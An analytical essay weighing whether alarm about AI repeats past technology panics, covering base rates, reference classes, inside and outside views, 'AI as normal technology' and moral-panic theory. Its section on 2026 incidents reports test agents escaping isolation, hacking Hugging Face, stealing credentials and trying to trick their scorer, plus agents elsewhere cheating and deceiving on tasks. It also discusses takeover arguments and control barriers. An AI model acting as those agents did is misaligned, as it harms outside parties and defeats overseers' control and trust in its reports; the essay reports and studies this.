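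Alarm would be evidence of safety only if people panicked more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. Suppose they panicked about 45 of the 90 safe technologies but only 2 of the 10 dangerous ones. Then an alarm would lower the chance of danger from 10% to about 4%. Public fear could follow this pattern, because asbestos dust is dull and kills slowly, whereas a comic book full of murders upsets parents at once. But someone who believes it does needs to know how often people raised the alarm over technologies that proved dangerous, and a list of foolish fears leaves those technologies out.

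It also matters who raises the alarm. If specialists in the same invented world warned about 4 of the dangerous technologies and 3 of the safe ones, 57% of the technologies they warned about would be dangerous, regardless of the public's poor record.

Catalogues like the Pessimists Archive can't supply that count, because their compilers look for fears that now seem silly. In the invented world, a compiler could accurately record the 45 false alarms, leave out the 8 true ones, and give readers the impression that alarms are always wrong, when in fact 85% are. A compiler who recorded only the true alarms would give the opposite impression. Adding more cases doesn't fix this unless the compiler gathers all the fears before judging which were right.

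### Which past cases to count

Someone who gathered every past fear about technology would still have to decide which ones bear on AI. Like any new thing, AI belongs to many classes at once. It is a consumer product, a labor-saving machine, a possible weapon and the subject of prophecies about the end of the world. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the *reference class problem*, and no class's record can show which class to choose.

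Narrowing the class of past cases doesn't reliably help. The remaining cases are more like AI, but there are fewer of them, and if the narrowing continues, only AI is left, with no track record. Choosing a class requires a view about which features matter. The same problem arose in a Belfer Center analysis of the Islamic State group. It began with 50 earlier movements that were similarly brutal and fanatical, including the Bolsheviks, and found that the most instructive ones depended on whether revolutionary politics or religious belief seemed more important.

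Even a well-chosen reference class may not settle the estimate. The same manifesto reports 16 cases in the last 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Yet after listing seven similarities and seven differences between 1914 and the present, one of the writers judged a war between the United States and China in the next decade "still unlikely". He may be wrong, but it isn't unreasonable for him to depart far from the historical rate of 75% because of such details.

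### The extinctions nobody could record

The record of past technologies can't include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be alive to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this gap the "anthropic shadow" and argue that it leads us to underestimate the rate of catastrophes that would have left nobody to do the estimating.

Others, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, reject that conclusion. Suppose it is equally likely that humanity was never in danger and that it had a 90% chance of dying out before now. The argument they reject implies that survivors should stay at 50%, because they would see a clean record either way. The opposing view is that survival is itself evidence, because it was ten times more likely if there was no danger. That raises the probability that humanity was never in danger to about 91%. John Leslie's firing squad story helps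 explain why. A prisoner who finds himself alive after fifty marksmen have fired could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to think his survival was no evidence of whether they meant to hit him.

The reply seems stronger, at least where someone could have asked about the danger beforehand. Either way, the dispute matters only for technologies that might have killed everyone. A smaller disaster, such as the bicycle ruining a country, would have left many people alive to report it.

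### How the size of a loss changes the sum

How much people should do about an unlikely harm depends on how bad it would be and how hard it is to prevent. A 3% chance of human extinction would be an emergency, even though a 3% chance of a ruined weekend isn't worth much trouble.

Suppose that precautions against each technology in the table above cost 1 unit and prevent a loss of 20 units if the technology is dangerous. Responding to all 53 alarms would cost 53 units and prevent losses of 160. A society that did so would be wrong 85% of the time but still gain 107 units overall. People accept this from smoke detectors, which mostly go off when there is no fire. If the potential losses were large, a low rate of false alarms would be worrying, because it would probably mean that people were missing real dangers.

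The calculation can also count against precautions, because they can lead to deaths too. Andreessen counts the delay of new medicines as a harm, and it could be a large one. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average, without counting future generations. On these invented figures, a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk by even that much. Andreessen would deny that delay reduces the risk at all, and these figures can't show whether it does.

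People can also abuse this reasoning in a well-known way. Anyone can invent a loss so big that a one in a trillion chance of preventing it seems to justify nearly any sacrifice. Alexander admits that nobody has a good theory of where such reasoning stops being sensible. He is just as critical of the opposite error, treating any uncertainty about a danger as permission to assume that all will be fine. Neither problem is a reason to ignore a several percent chance of disaster, but only evidence about AI can show whether its risk is that high.

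### The case for base rates

Defenders of the historical comparison have a good reply. Even if the classes are debatable and the catalogues biased, without the comparison people in practice rely on whichever detailed story they find most convincing, and there is evidence that detailed stories mislead even experts.

EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* defines its two terms with a classic example from a 1993 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A team designing a school curriculum wants to know how long it will take. It can take the *inside view* and estimate from the plan, the people and the work that remains, or take the *outside view*, also called reference class forecasting, and estimate from how long similar teams took. Kahneman had belonged to such a team. Its members, one of them an expert on curricula, all guessed between 18 and 30 months. When someone then asked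 the expert about other teams, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, facts he hadn't thought to use in his own guess. Kahneman's team took eight years.

Before the 2008 crisis, Carmen Reinhart and Ken Rogoff had assembled a database of 350 financial crises over eight centuries. The Belfer Center credits them with predicting a slow recovery when others argued that government stimulus would bring a quick one. Those who expected a quick recovery had a plausible account of why this crisis would be different. Reinhart and Rogoff had called their book *This Time is Different* because people in a crisis so often believe that it is.

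Stories about AI catastrophe are often long, and length makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a scenario needs six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has a 26% chance. Someone who finds each step reasonable is unlikely to feel that the conclusion is probably false. The same is true of long stories in which AI cures every disease.

The economist Robin Hanson has pressed this kind of argument on Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, for about two decades. In an October 2005 email exchange, Yudkowsky held that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons don't need such close similarity. He suggested taking all the cases in which somebody predicted an event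 and said that nothing like it had ever happened, then finding out how often the event occurred and how long it took. The proposal is clever because it turns the claim that AI is unprecedented into a reference class. Yudkowsky answered that if the class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view. Hanson proposed collecting these data in his email but didn't supply them.

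Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at much greater length in late 2008. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* describes the main subject as the likelihood of "FOOM", in which an AI system's abilities rise very fast, partly because it improves itself. Hanson compares AI with the few earlier jumps in the speed of economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. He expects people to explain why the next jump will be an exception, as they once explained why the old rules didn't apply to internet companies. He advises keeping "a wary open mind".

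Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* objects to invoking the outside view to end an argument. One blogger had grouped the belief that AI will transform the world with earlier beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with past jumps in economic growth and got a very different forecast. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". He accepts that the outside view is excellent for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, and says it works when you have a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. But when people look twenty years ahead and choose one class from a hundred candidates, he argues, their choice already assumes their conclusion.

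That seems a good test, and the nine technologies on dossier.today's list fail it. Bicycles and telegraphs are very different, but neither takes a series of actions towards a goal, as AI agents do. Hanson's growth jumps are too few to pass. But Yudkowsky's preferred method has no comparable record of success at long range either. Hanson has complained that critics who call his estimates arbitrary offer no other way to estimate the rates, and appeal only to uncertainty. That complaint is fair against anyone who argues from the mere possibility of disaster, but it has less force where the mechanism is well understood. Someone who wanted to know whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would end humanity would work out the blast, the fires and the damage to the world economy, because the history of how quickly economies change would be no help.

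The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used to recommend the outside view but came to think the term was doing more harm than good. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he lists things he had heard people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. Forecasting research gives good support to reference classes, and he thinks people use that research to lend credibility to the other methods. He estimates, from impression rather than a count, that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He describes analogy as like a reference class but with lower standards, since the cases can be few and only weakly similar.

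He also quotes a description of the original method, which uses "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". A forecaster can't tell which respects are relevant without some understanding of how the thing being forecast works. So even proper use of the outside view can't entirely replace the inside view.

One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post disagreed with his advice to drop the terms. The reviewer found the distinction extremely helpful in practice and thought people should instead say more exactly what they mean. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger advice. Another commenter kept using the terms for a broader contrast, between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms.

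Probability theory shows how to combine the record of past alarms with evidence about a specific technology. In the invented world above, the odds of danger after an alarm are 8 to 45, a 15% chance. Suppose we then learn something about the technology that would be ten times as likely if it were dangerous. The odds become 80 to 45, a 64% chance, and the poor record of past alarms no longer matters very much. If the new fact would be only one and a half times as likely, the chance rises to just 21%, and the estimate still depends mostly on the record. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about which of these cases is closer to the truth for AI.

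## The case that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies

People who think AI is fundamentally new usually agree that many old fears were silly. They say the comparison fails because earlier inventions did nothing unless somebody used them. A printing press can't decide what to print. AI agents pursue goals, may come to outperform people at most tasks, and already help to build their successors. Old technologies turned out well partly because people could see what the technologies were doing and change course, so these differences, if real, are the kind that would make the analogy fail on Bartha's account.

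The best-known scientists who hold this view are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who disagrees with them, so understanding the technology doesn't settle the question. Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. He points out that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones, and he expects AI to become more intelligent than we are. Bengio worries most about AI agents that pursue their own goals, and has proposed building AI that only explains and predicts. If that would work, the dangerous difference would lie in agents rather than in AI generally, and developers could choose not to build them.

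Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the starkest version in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI system more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will aim for. Its aims will probably match the intended ones only roughly. The mismatch matters little while the system is weak, but a system that outperformed people at nearly everything could take what it needed for its own aims, and people would get no second try. LeCun's remark that clever people don't usually seek to dominate others only partly answers this, because even a system with no wish to dominate would find almost any aim easier to reach with more resources and no human interference.

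### AI beside printing, radio and nuclear weapons

| | Printing | Radio | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Authors, printers, readers | Broadcasters and listeners | People who order their use | Usually a person, but an agent chooses many of its own steps |
| Breadth of use | Anything people write | Speech, music, signals | War and deterrence | Much of the work people do on computers, and growing |
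| Speed of spread | Decades | Most American homes in about 20 years | Nine states in about 80 years | 40% of American adults in two years, mostly for light use |
| Can people reverse the harm? | Often, but slowly | Often | Not after a large war | Often for ordinary errors; disputed for loss of control |
| Do the makers warn? | Rarely | Some complained about the programmes | Yes, from 1945 | Yes, including heads of leading companies |

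Most of the features the table lists for AI have a precedent in an earlier technology. Printing was about as broad in scope, and physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb warned about it. AI is unusual in combining broad scope and fast spread with harm that might be permanent. Makrehchi (2025) notes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that nuclear weapons need rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas an AI model spreads cheaply once its developer releases it.

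AI looks most novel in the top row, though even there the usual claim is too strong. A land mine kills without anyone choosing the moment, and automated trading probably played a part in the 2010 stock market "Flash Crash". Unlike a mine, though, an AI agent can look for another way to reach its target and come up with methods that neither its makers nor its users thought of, as some agents did in 2026.

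### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that the agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Criminals had already used AI to write code and fraudulent emails, but Hugging Face said that an autonomous system carried out this entire intrusion and stole internal credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face saw no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

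OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The models write out their reasoning as they work, so the investigators could look at why they joined. According to the report, agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents feared a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

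The test was also faulty. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. And OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a released product would behave this way. These facts don't fully excuse the behavior, though, because customers also set impossible tasks by mistake, and they don't want an agent to respond by breaking into someone else's systems.

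Agents at companies other than OpenAI have misbehaved too. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Before the July attack, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

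I think the July incident supports only part of the difference-in-kind argument, because it is strong evidence that agents will exceed their instructions but much weaker evidence that they want anything beyond the task in front of them. Andreessen's view implied that no system would pursue an aim its makers never gave it, work around their controls and do real damage. The July agents did the last two, but whether their aim was new is debatable, because the test rewarded a good score and the agents found an outrageous way to seek it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say this is how things go wrong, since a system learns to pursue the measure rather than what its makers meant by it. A sceptic can answer that the agents were trying to hack because OpenAI had told them to, and went after the wrong target. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

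The investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though METR calls such agents "often-unreliable". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", but the evidence that it was a major warning shot is much better than the evidence that it might be the last.

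### The reply that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case on the other side in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep control of, and they expect its large effects on the economy and society to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't mean unimportant.

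"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that people tend to run together. *Invention* is developing a new AI method, such as the large language model, and *innovation* is making products that use it. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use such a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, which may require new habits, laws and ways of organising work. A sudden advance in invention doesn't speed up the later stages by the same amount. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and workforce around it. The 40% of American adults who used generative AI in August 2024 used it for somewhere between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

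Progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on roads with people on them. Good test results can also mislead. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

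Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the word "intelligence". They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people gained theirs from tools, not from better brains. A very capable AI system would therefore face people who have AI of their own. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing without limit. They hope to use audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs to keep capable systems from acquiring power, and they put little faith in training a system to have the right aims. The July attack casts some doubt on this approach, because the agents got past barriers of roughly this kind. It doesn't refute the approach, since an engineer could fairly reply that the barriers were badly built and that there are known ways to build better ones.

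Kapoor and Narayanan have said themselves that their argument from slow diffusion covers fewer fears than many readers assume. In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but not of safety, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their essay. They pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on *resilience*, which means spreading many defences through society. I'd add that an agent that slips out of control doesn't have to wait for adoption either, so decades of slow diffusion may protect a translator's job but don't address the gravest fear about AI.

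In the same month they criticised Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not report checking for copied code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

The two camps can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. AI has brought surprises, such as how many people would take up with AI companions. Thompson thinks dangers that surprise the developers make AI abnormal. The companion piece *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that surprise is normal, because cars and social media also had effects nobody predicted, and some widely predicted harms, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, have not materialised. Surprise is normal in how society responds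 to a technology, but earlier makers seldom had to discover by experiment what their own machine would try to do.

Critics have attacked the essay's other arguments. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the "speed limits" and denies that control can be enough without alignment, the work of giving AI systems the right aims. *AI is not normal technology* grants that the job market of 2035 may still be recognisable, but argues that two of the essay's predictions have failed or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They deserve credit for making predictions that could be proved wrong. But the persuasion prediction only covers getting people to act against their own interests, so a study in which AI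 merely changes people's opinions wouldn't refute it.

### Machines that help to build their successors

Slow adoption elsewhere would matter less if the companies that make AI were the quickest to adopt it. A printing press could not design a better press, but if AI systems did most AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. The "FOOM" that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about is also known as an *intelligence explosion*. According to a passage in the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developers might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. The passage also calls the technology one of the best ways for our species to advance.

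In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The *singularity* is a supposed point at which technology changes so fast that human affairs can't go on as before. Anthropic says that its model, Claude, already helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. But Axios adds that the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement and that humans still choose the research goals. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect automation to keep growing gradually, without any one moment when self-improvement arrives.

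People have been predicting the singularity for longer than computers have existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) discusses the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output doubled at regular intervals. He made this into a law of acceleration, extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version is more careful. He accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that one that improves faster always succeeds it, so overall progress continues. He expects the singularity in the mid-2040s.

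Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", and distinguish those who think this inevitable from those who think it likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom belongs to the second group. He says the transformation depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible, and that neither is certain. Fisher and Severini think anyone who claims inevitability bears a heavy burden of proof. Companies and governments that believe the transformation is inevitable will race to be first, because they think someone is certain to win the prize.

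Many people who say that AI has no precedent dismiss the record of old panics as a guide and then rely on another piece of history, a rising curve, to predict what will happen and when. Adams's coal figures were real, but he erred in extending them to something else. This criticism applies much more strongly to dated forecasts than to Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, which is about what a superintelligent system would do if anyone built one.

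### Advice from three different pasts

People who accept that AI differs from the bicycle still have to decide what it resembles, and the advice that follows depends on their choice. Makrehchi, a computer engineer, examines three comparisons.

If AI is like nuclear technology, the worst outcome matters most and some mistakes are permanent. Governments and companies would then need independent audits, incident reports, tracking of computing power and export controls, all put in place much faster than the usual pace of treaties. If AI is like the Industrial Revolution, growth will probably come, but some people will lose out before most gain. The remedies are retraining, insurance against lost wages, and competition policy. If AI is the next step after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, a few companies will probably dominate production while nearly everyone uses their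 products. People would have less privacy, and open-source projects would act as a counterweight to the dominant companies.

Makrehchi considers the comparisons complementary, but they conflict on some questions. Under the internet comparison, a model that anyone may download is a healthy check on large companies, while under the nuclear comparison it is close to the spread of weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for policy because preventing the spread of bombs depends on controlling enriched uranium, and AI has no such physical bottleneck. They think rivals can match the most advanced systems within months. Nuclear-style controls may therefore not work for AI, but it doesn't follow that the danger is smaller.

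He also observes that no past revolution was a true singularity, since people eventually governed each one through new institutions. That is reassuring about AI only if people remain able to govern it while the new institutions develop. One of several tests he proposes for whether AI is leaving the old pattern is whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. By that test, AI has not clearly broken with the past yet, though it is moving in that direction.

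### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out which beliefs separate optimists from pessimists. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared, and used several language models to break what guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the underlying disagreements.

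On existential risk, about 40% of those points of disagreement were about what causes what, and about 26% were forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts, half the share one would expect given how often the speakers appealed to facts, and 11% were about values. So the sides mostly agree about what AI is now and what would be terrible, but disagree about how it works and what comes next.

Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new inventions and will again. Yampolskiy replies that a catastrophe which ends humanity leaves nobody to develop a countermeasure. Both can accept the historical record and still disagree about whether it applies to a harm that nobody can recover from. They also disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep pace. Koçak and colleagues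 summarise the wider debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers designed and can therefore control, while pessimists tend to see it as something whose abilities and failures its makers can't foresee.

Nearly half of the conflicts about jobs were over forecasts, mainly about whether new work will replace old work as it did before. Optimism about jobs can therefore be correct without supporting optimism about extinction.

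One podcast is an odd sample of expert opinion, and language models did most of the reading, although two people who checked 200 of the extracted arguments found no invented content. The recordings also end in March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack is direct evidence on the question of design versus emergence, because OpenAI built the models and ran the test but did not foresee what its agents would do in it. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could recover from a worse failure, since Hugging Face did recover, using AI to help detect the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened.

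## Whether reactions to AI fit the theory of moral panic

Several writers who expect fear of AI to pass call it a moral panic. Sociologists have used that term for more than fifty years and argued about it for nearly as long, so the claim can be checked against published criteria. Those criteria may fit some fears of AI and not others, since people who object to a data centre in their town may have no opinion about human extinction.

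### Cohen's account and the five criteria

In 1964 two rival British youth groups, the mods and the rockers, caused disturbances in seaside towns, and the press and politicians reacted as though society were under attack. The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied that reaction in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). In his account, a person, group or condition first comes to look like a threat to society's values, and the mass media present it as a stereotype. Then "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" speak out against it. Experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities find a way to cope, more often an old one than a new one. The trouble may then fade or get worse.

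Cohen called the people who get the blame *folk devils*. He also noticed that the reaction can make the trouble worse, because publicity and heavy policing harden the original offenders and make them more attractive to imitators.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds that in Cohen's cases people treated the misconduct as a symptom of a supposed wider decline, saying "It's not just this." Someone who concludes from one student's machine-written essay that thought is dying is doing the same.

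The usual checklist comes from a textbook first published in 1994. It has five criteria:

- *Concern*: people become more worried about the conduct of some group.
- *Hostility*: they grow more hostile to that group, which they see as responsible for the threat.
- *Consensus*: they widely agree that the threat is real and serious.
- *Disproportion*: they worry more than a realistic appraisal would justify.
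- *Volatility*: the worry erupts suddenly, and may subside just as quickly.

A moral panic can be about something harmful. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in the second edition of their textbook *Moral Panics*, discuss the American scare over methamphetamine. They accept that the drug is harmful but question news reports that trying it led to "instant addiction". Other panics have been about something that didn't exist. Garland thinks the British scare of the early 1990s about satanic child abuse was entirely delusional, and people were still in prison because of it when he wrote.

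### Why the label can't settle the risk

Four of the criteria concern how people behave, and a pollster or historian can look for them without knowing anything about AI. Disproportion compares people's behaviour with the size of the danger. If AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the public has reacted far too little, but if the chance is one in ten million, much of the anguish is excessive. The marches and headlines could look the same in both cases, so calling the fear of extinction a moral panic is not evidence that the risk is small.

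Some critics have concluded that nobody can measure disproportion and that sociologists should drop the concept. Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, points out that they contradict themselves when they say the alarm over LSD in the 1960s was proportionate to the threat, since they couldn't know this without comparing the two.

Goode's own method is to compare reactions to harms of a similar kind. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD more dangerous than the Vietnam war. The press spread a shoddy study claiming that the drug damaged chromosomes, and paid much less attention to a careful refutation in 1971. Alcohol, which can cause delusions and does irreparable damage to unborn children, provoked far less outrage. Goode also lists clues that a panic may be under way, including atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes described as typical,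 words such as "epidemic" and "unprecedented", and proposals to suspend constitutional rights.

These methods suit harms that can be counted, so they would work reasonably well for the claim that data centres are draining a town's water supply. They work badly for a harm that has never happened, because there is nothing to count and no similar harm to compare it with. The clue about language is weak too, since a person who correctly warned of an unprecedented danger would probably call it unprecedented.

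Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the claim that child pornography on the internet was a major problem. Jenkins found so much of it, and it was so much worse than he had imagined, that he tried to raise public concern instead. His experience with panics had given him a reasonable first guess, but he had to study the problem itself to learn that the guess was wrong.

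### Orben's cycle and the slowness of science

Amy Orben shows how closely each technology panic resembles the one before, and people who expect fear of AI to pass could cite her work in support. But her main complaint is that science is too slow to establish whether the worry is justified. She calls the pattern Sisyphean, after the man in Greek myth who must roll the same boulder up a hill forever, and divides it into four stages.

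A technology panic starts when people think a new technology affects everyone in the same way and link it to a trend that already worries them, such as poor mental health among teenagers. Politicians then take up the cause and ask scientists to investigate. Both groups benefit. As Britain's health secretary, Matt Hancock got good press for promoting limits on teenagers' screen time, though Orben says relatively little came of it. Researchers who study the question can expect funding and attention.

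In the third stage, the researchers start afresh because they have no shared theory that would let them build on work about older technologies. They first ask whether the new technology harms children in general, which is too broad a question to have a useful answer. Later they study particular ages and kinds of use, and consider whether unhappy children turn to the technology as well as whether it makes them unhappy. This takes years, and in the fourth stage a newer technology arrives before they have an answer. The public turns to that instead, and the researchers go back to the broad question.

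The worries may still be justified. Orben writes that truly harmful technologies may not exist yet, but that it is "just a matter of time" until they do. She takes up David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time a technology's bad effects are plain, society is organized around it and control has become slow and expensive. She would therefore let panels of experts recommend policies before the evidence is complete, with other researchers checking the results and correcting mistakes. But she is wary of restricting a technology until its makers prove it safe, because that could block useful inventions.

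*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025), published in *Science*, begins with the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, in 2017. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her suicide, yet scientists were still debating whether and how digital technologies cause harm.

According to the University of Cambridge's account of the paper, the delay sustains itself. Technology companies spend too little on safety research and obstruct access to their data. This leaves the work to outside scientists, who have far fewer resources and can't produce strong evidence quickly. Governments find it hard to regulate without such evidence, so the companies have even less reason to pay for it. Orben and Matias extend this complaint to AI, saying that companies have released generative AI to millions of people before completing basic safety tests.

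They propose public registries where people can report harms, much as drivers' crash reports inform car safety. They also want "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. The standard would fall further if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. This is a sensible response to slow science, provided people remember that enough evidence to try out a safer design may be far too little to show that the old design hurt anyone.

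Other researchers worry more about getting the answer wrong. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) think weak methods led researchers to misunderstand the harms of social media. They want the coming research on AI and young people to be "measured, incremental". This approach is hard to combine with speed, although both groups want to stop researchers from repeating old mistakes.

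Careful experiments can also understate a harm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), by Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Orben, Arvind Narayanan and others, describes a Facebook experiment with a message that let American users share that they had voted. The direct effect was about 60,000 extra votes, and the effect on users' friends added another 280,000. A study of only the users who saw the message would have missed most of the extra votes.

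Bak-Coleman and colleagues also imagine testing whether a language-learning app works by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would forget very little, and a careless researcher might conclude that the app had taught them nothing. A study in which people give up a chatbot for a week could go wrong in the same way. So when a panic ends without proof of harm, there may have been no harm, or nobody may have run a study capable of finding it.

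Reactions to children's use of chatbots fit the early stages of Orben's cycle fairly well. It is harder to see how the last stage, in which worry moves to a newer technology, would apply to AI. Television replaced radio as the thing parents worried about, but the next device to alarm them will probably include AI.

### When the makers raise the alarm

In Cohen's account, the people who sound the alarm are disapproving outsiders, but many of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that build it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that this reverses the usual pattern of a moral panic. They say the idea of catastrophic risk is promoted mainly by the chief executives, chief scientists and big investors of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The folk devil has also changed, from a marginalized group to an imaginary, hugely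 capable machine.

Luccioni and LaCroix think the companies gain from this in several ways. Claiming that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful, which attracts investors. Fear can lead to licensing rules that large laboratories can afford and small rivals can't. It also draws attention away from current complaints about electricity, water, working conditions and copyright. They argue that after the July attack on Hugging Face, talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of the technology.

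Andreessen makes a similar accusation from the opposite political direction in his story of the Bootleggers. He wants governments to leave AI companies alone, while Luccioni and LaCroix want governments to apply existing laws on negligence, competition and consumer protection, and to write new ones for particular uses.

The inversion is less new than they suggest. Garland describes how record producers did all they could to provoke a moral panic about the drug Ecstasy at raves, because it would give their music free publicity. This supports the idea that a business can profit from fear of what it sells. The example also shows the idea's limits, since nobody could learn how dangerous Ecstasy was by studying the producers' motives.

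Commercial motives can't explain where the fear of AI came from, either. Yudkowsky and Hanson held their long debate about runaway AI in 2008, seven years before OpenAI was founded. Hinton left Google over his fears. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention both warnings from some of the field's most revered researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures. The companies may still have amplified the alarm and shaped it to suit themselves.

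The rival explanation is that insiders warn because they know the most. In July 2026 employees in the industry issued their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which is harder to dismiss as marketing than a chief executive's speech. Employees can see test results and near misses that outsiders can't, and those who hold shares in their companies would probably lose money if development slowed. But their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because people who work together tend to pick up one another's beliefs, including an exaggerated idea of how powerful their product is.

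Decisions that lose a company money are better evidence of its concern than letters. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to Reuters, the company shelved the October release of a new model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back a product means giving up sales, at least for a while. Even if OpenAI was protecting itself from lawsuits and bad publicity after the July attack, that motive makes sense only if the company thought the model might do damage.

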